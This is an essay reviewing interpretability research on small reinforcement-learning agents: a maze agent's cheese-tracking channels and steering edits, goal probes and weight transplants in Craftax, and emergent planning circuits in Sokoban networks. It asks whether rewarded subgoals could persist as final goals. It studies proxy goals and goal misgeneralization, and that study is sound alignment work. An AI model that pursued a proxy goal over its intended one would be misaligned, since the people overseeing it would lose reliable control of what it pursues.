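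The straight-line distance is the interesting one because an agent working out the best route would consider only the number of steps. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing the cheese nearby makes the agent pursue it. The evidence for this is rather weak. Without the straight-line distance, the model still predicts correctly 81.7% of the time, and in four of the 13 networks they checked, the distance had no effect or the opposite effect.

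Mini and colleagues found what looks like a record of the cheese's location in the network. Halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. By eye, they picked out 11 channels whose high values moved with the cheese. To test these channels, they replaced the values in them with values from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

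The 11% suggests that the channels carry something besides the cheese's position. In another test, Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' values with values from another maze and averaged the change in move probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes. The average change was 0.88% when the other maze had the cheese in the same place and 1.26% when it was chosen at random. The same swaps in 11 randomly chosen channels produced changes of 0.60% and 0.54%, respectively. They admit that this result is weaker than they would expect if the channels tracked only the cheese.

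In one experiment, they changed just one of the network's 32,768 values at this layer, setting a value in channel 55 to +5.5. The agent often walked to the part of the maze corresponding to that value. It sometimes failed to go there, just as it sometimes failed to go to real cheese, and it was harder to steer to squares far from the route to the top right corner.

Mini and colleagues scored each edit by the average probability, per step, that the agent would take the direct route to the chosen square. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, the score was 0.647 for editing channel 55 and 0.695 for editing all 11 channels. An agent with a probability of 0.695 at every step would walk straight to a square ten steps away only about 3% of the time. Moving the cheese worked better than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must also track it.

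They could also weaken the agent's pursuit of the cheese. They recorded the activity at this layer with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference from the layer's activity while the agent was moving. This made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and it usually behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the difference instead had no effect. A difference recorded in one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

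These results are what we would expect if the channels record where the cheese is. If they instead recorded how strongly the cheese attracts the agent, they should work wherever the cheese lies, and increasing them should make the agent pursue it more strongly. Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations, which is fair in that the agent tends to go to the location they indicate. But the edits would work equally well on a network that had only learned to approach whatever shows up in those channels.

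Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the agent there, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. Adding the corner vector and subtracting the cheese vector together produced both effects. The network therefore seems to contain one tendency towards the cheese, the intended goal, and another towards the corner, the proxy. Which one prevails seems to depend on the maze's layout. A subgoal could gain influence in such a network by prevailing in more layouts, with no single moment when it became the agent's goal.

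### Reflexes in Craftax

The achievements in the game Craftax, a two-dimensional relative of *Minecraft*, are closer to subgoals than the cheese or the corner, neither of which was one. The game rewards the agent the first time it completes each achievement, and many achievements are needed for others. For instance, making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood.

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a 2025 write-up of preliminary research, examines an agent trained on this game for 1 billion steps. The agent is a transformer network with about 5 million parameters that works on a store of recent observations. The author wanted to find where the network represented its current goal and replace it with a different one.

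The first attempt used linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's internal values. The weights were trained to predict which of several candidate goals the agent was pursuing. The probes were highly accurate, but so were probes that received only the agent's raw observation. The author concluded that the agent did not linearly represent these goals. Pushing the network's activity in the directions the probes had found did not make the agent pursue other goals.

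In the second attempt, the author further trained copies of the agent with a reward for one thing only, such as killing cows, and then transplanted some of the resulting weights into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original to do as well on the new reward as the specially trained copy.

The author thinks the agent has goal-specific reflexes. On this view, some set of weights makes the agent more likely to gather coal in certain conditions, and training on coal strengthens that response. The author found no general mechanism for pursuing long-term goals that could be redirected to a new goal, and calls the results from the weights inconclusive.

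This interpretation is plausible, but the transplant is weaker evidence for it than it may seem. Because the transplanted weights came from training on the new reward, they might adjust a reflex the agent already had or add a new one. Every task in the experiment was useful in ordinary play, and most had earned a reward there. Comparing these tasks with a pointless one, such as walking in circles around a tree, would help distinguish the two possibilities. If an agent needed far more transplanted weights to circle the tree than to gather coal, the coal weights would probably be building on something already present.

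If the author is right about reflexes, this agent shows how a rewarded subgoal could persist without the agent's goal changing. Its response to coal would stay in the weights until training weakened it, so the agent would gather coal it had no use for, even if it didn't value coal.

### Plans in Sokoban

Other small networks do seem to look ahead. Several groups have studied a kind of recurrent network called DRC that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible. DRC keeps an internal state from one move to the next and updates it several times before each move. It has no built-in planning procedure or model of the game.

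Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and acts on the result. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better on the network's internal values than on the raw observation. Their predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, and became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move.

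To test whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They then altered the network's activity so that the squares on the short route registered as "never", and added the direction that starts the long route. The table shows the percentage of levels the agent solved by the long route, for edits based on the trained probes and for random edits of similar size.

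| Layer edited | Agent's own route, probe edit | Agent's own route, random edit | Box's route, probe edit | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

On simple levels made for the purpose, the probe edits clearly did better than the random edits, whose success varied widely. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested a similar network on hard levels. Their probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. When they edited the network to push a box in a specific new direction, the edit worked 49.3% of the time. It often failed when the push would have left the box stuck. In 82.5% of cases, at least one alternative direction worked without trapping the box.

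Sokoban agents also receive a reward for a subgoal. Taufeeque and colleagues gave 1 point for each box pushed onto a target, −1 for each box pushed off, 10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for each step. An agent that overvalued placing boxes would push the first one into place even when it blocked the others. The network made this mistake in levels that it solved only when given six extra steps of computation before its first move. Without those steps, it placed the first box about four steps too early.

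The reward doesn't favour this haste. With four boxes, finishing the level earns 14 points before step penalties, while an agent that has locked one box out can earn at most 3. The extra time also removed the mistake, with the same weights and rewards. So the early placement probably came from an unfinished plan, a form of incompetence, rather than from a goal of placing boxes. Without the extra-time test, it would have looked very much like a subgoal that had taken over.

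The agent also sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, even though every step carries a penalty of 0.1. It apparently does this to get more time to plan. When Taufeeque and colleagues made it wait for six steps first, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. They also found that the plan improved faster during circles than at other times. An observer could similarly mistake this circling for leftover exploration. A recurrent agent might detour to a useless key to gain planning time, and an experimenter could check by giving it time to think before it moves.

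### How the plan forms, and what it leaves out

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. Certain channels each stand for a direction, and a high value at a square means that the agent will push a box that way when one is there. The network first marks squares next to the boxes and targets, then extends these marks one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which spread back along a path and erase dead ends. Where two directions are marked on the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

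When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what 59 of these path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. They analysed one network in detail and found the main parts of the mechanism in four others.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that runs its own search. They also argue that the path channels resemble a value function. The first claim is fairly convincing, at least for a loose sense of search, but the second is less secure because the training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, while the strength of a path in these channels does not depend on its length. The network generally takes the shorter of two paths because that one connects a box to a target first, not because the path channels store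 a higher value for it. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer path.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of how good each plan was and found none. They suggested, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. But a failed probe of this kind does not rule out a preference between plans, because it would miss one that comes from the timing of the network's updates, even though such a preference reliably affects what the agent does.

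The Craftax probes could have missed a goal for a simpler reason. If an agent always looks for wood when it has none, a probe on the raw observation will predict that goal perfectly from the inventory. A probe on the network cannot do better, whether or not the network represents the goal. To tell whether it does, an experimenter needs situations in which identical observations go with different goals, perhaps because of something the agent saw earlier.

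The failed edits in Craftax are somewhat better evidence, but the network may not use a direction even if it predicts a goal. In Sokoban, edits based on a probe for the agent's own movements succeeded 20.7% of the time, while edits to the channels that Taufeeque and colleagues later identified by hand succeeded 53.2% of the time. The probe had apparently relied partly on channels that merely correlated with the movements.

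### Where a means could differ from an end

The Craftax and Sokoban results are compatible, because the games favor different strategies. In Craftax, the observation and inventory often make the best next step clear, so an agent can do well by reacting to what it sees. In Sokoban, an agent that responds only to what is nearby will soon trap a box. The DRC network's layers also match the squares of the grid, which probably makes it easier to learn to extend a path. A maze with one key and one door is more like Craftax, because the rule "approach a key, then approach a door" would solve every training level without a plan.

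It isn't clear that terminalization could occur in a network that works this way. The rule "approach a key" contains no record of what the key is for, so nothing in it can change when the key stops being a means to an end. The rule would be the same whether the designer had rewarded keys or only doors, and whether or not the door was still locked. One could call a persistent rule of this kind a final goal, but that would describe only the behaviour.

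If a network planned as the Sokoban agent does, its internal paths could reveal whether it treated the key as a means or an end. If the key were a means, the network would extend a path backwards from the locked door to the key, and would form no such path when the door was open. If the key had become an end, a path would start from the key even when the door was open. Copies of the network saved during training could show whether the first pattern came before the second. An experimenter could also edit the network so that an open door registered as locked. If the key were only a means, this edit should make the agent fetch it.

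We can't tell from the Sokoban network whether rewarded subgoals persist as goals, because its rewarded subgoal and its final goal are so closely related. Its paths start from individual targets, each worth 1 point, and a level is finished when every target has a box. Taufeeque and colleagues describe no separate representation of finishing the level, though they could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. The network may only ever plan to put boxes on targets, in which case the rewarded subgoal would have been its goal from the start and never a means to something else.
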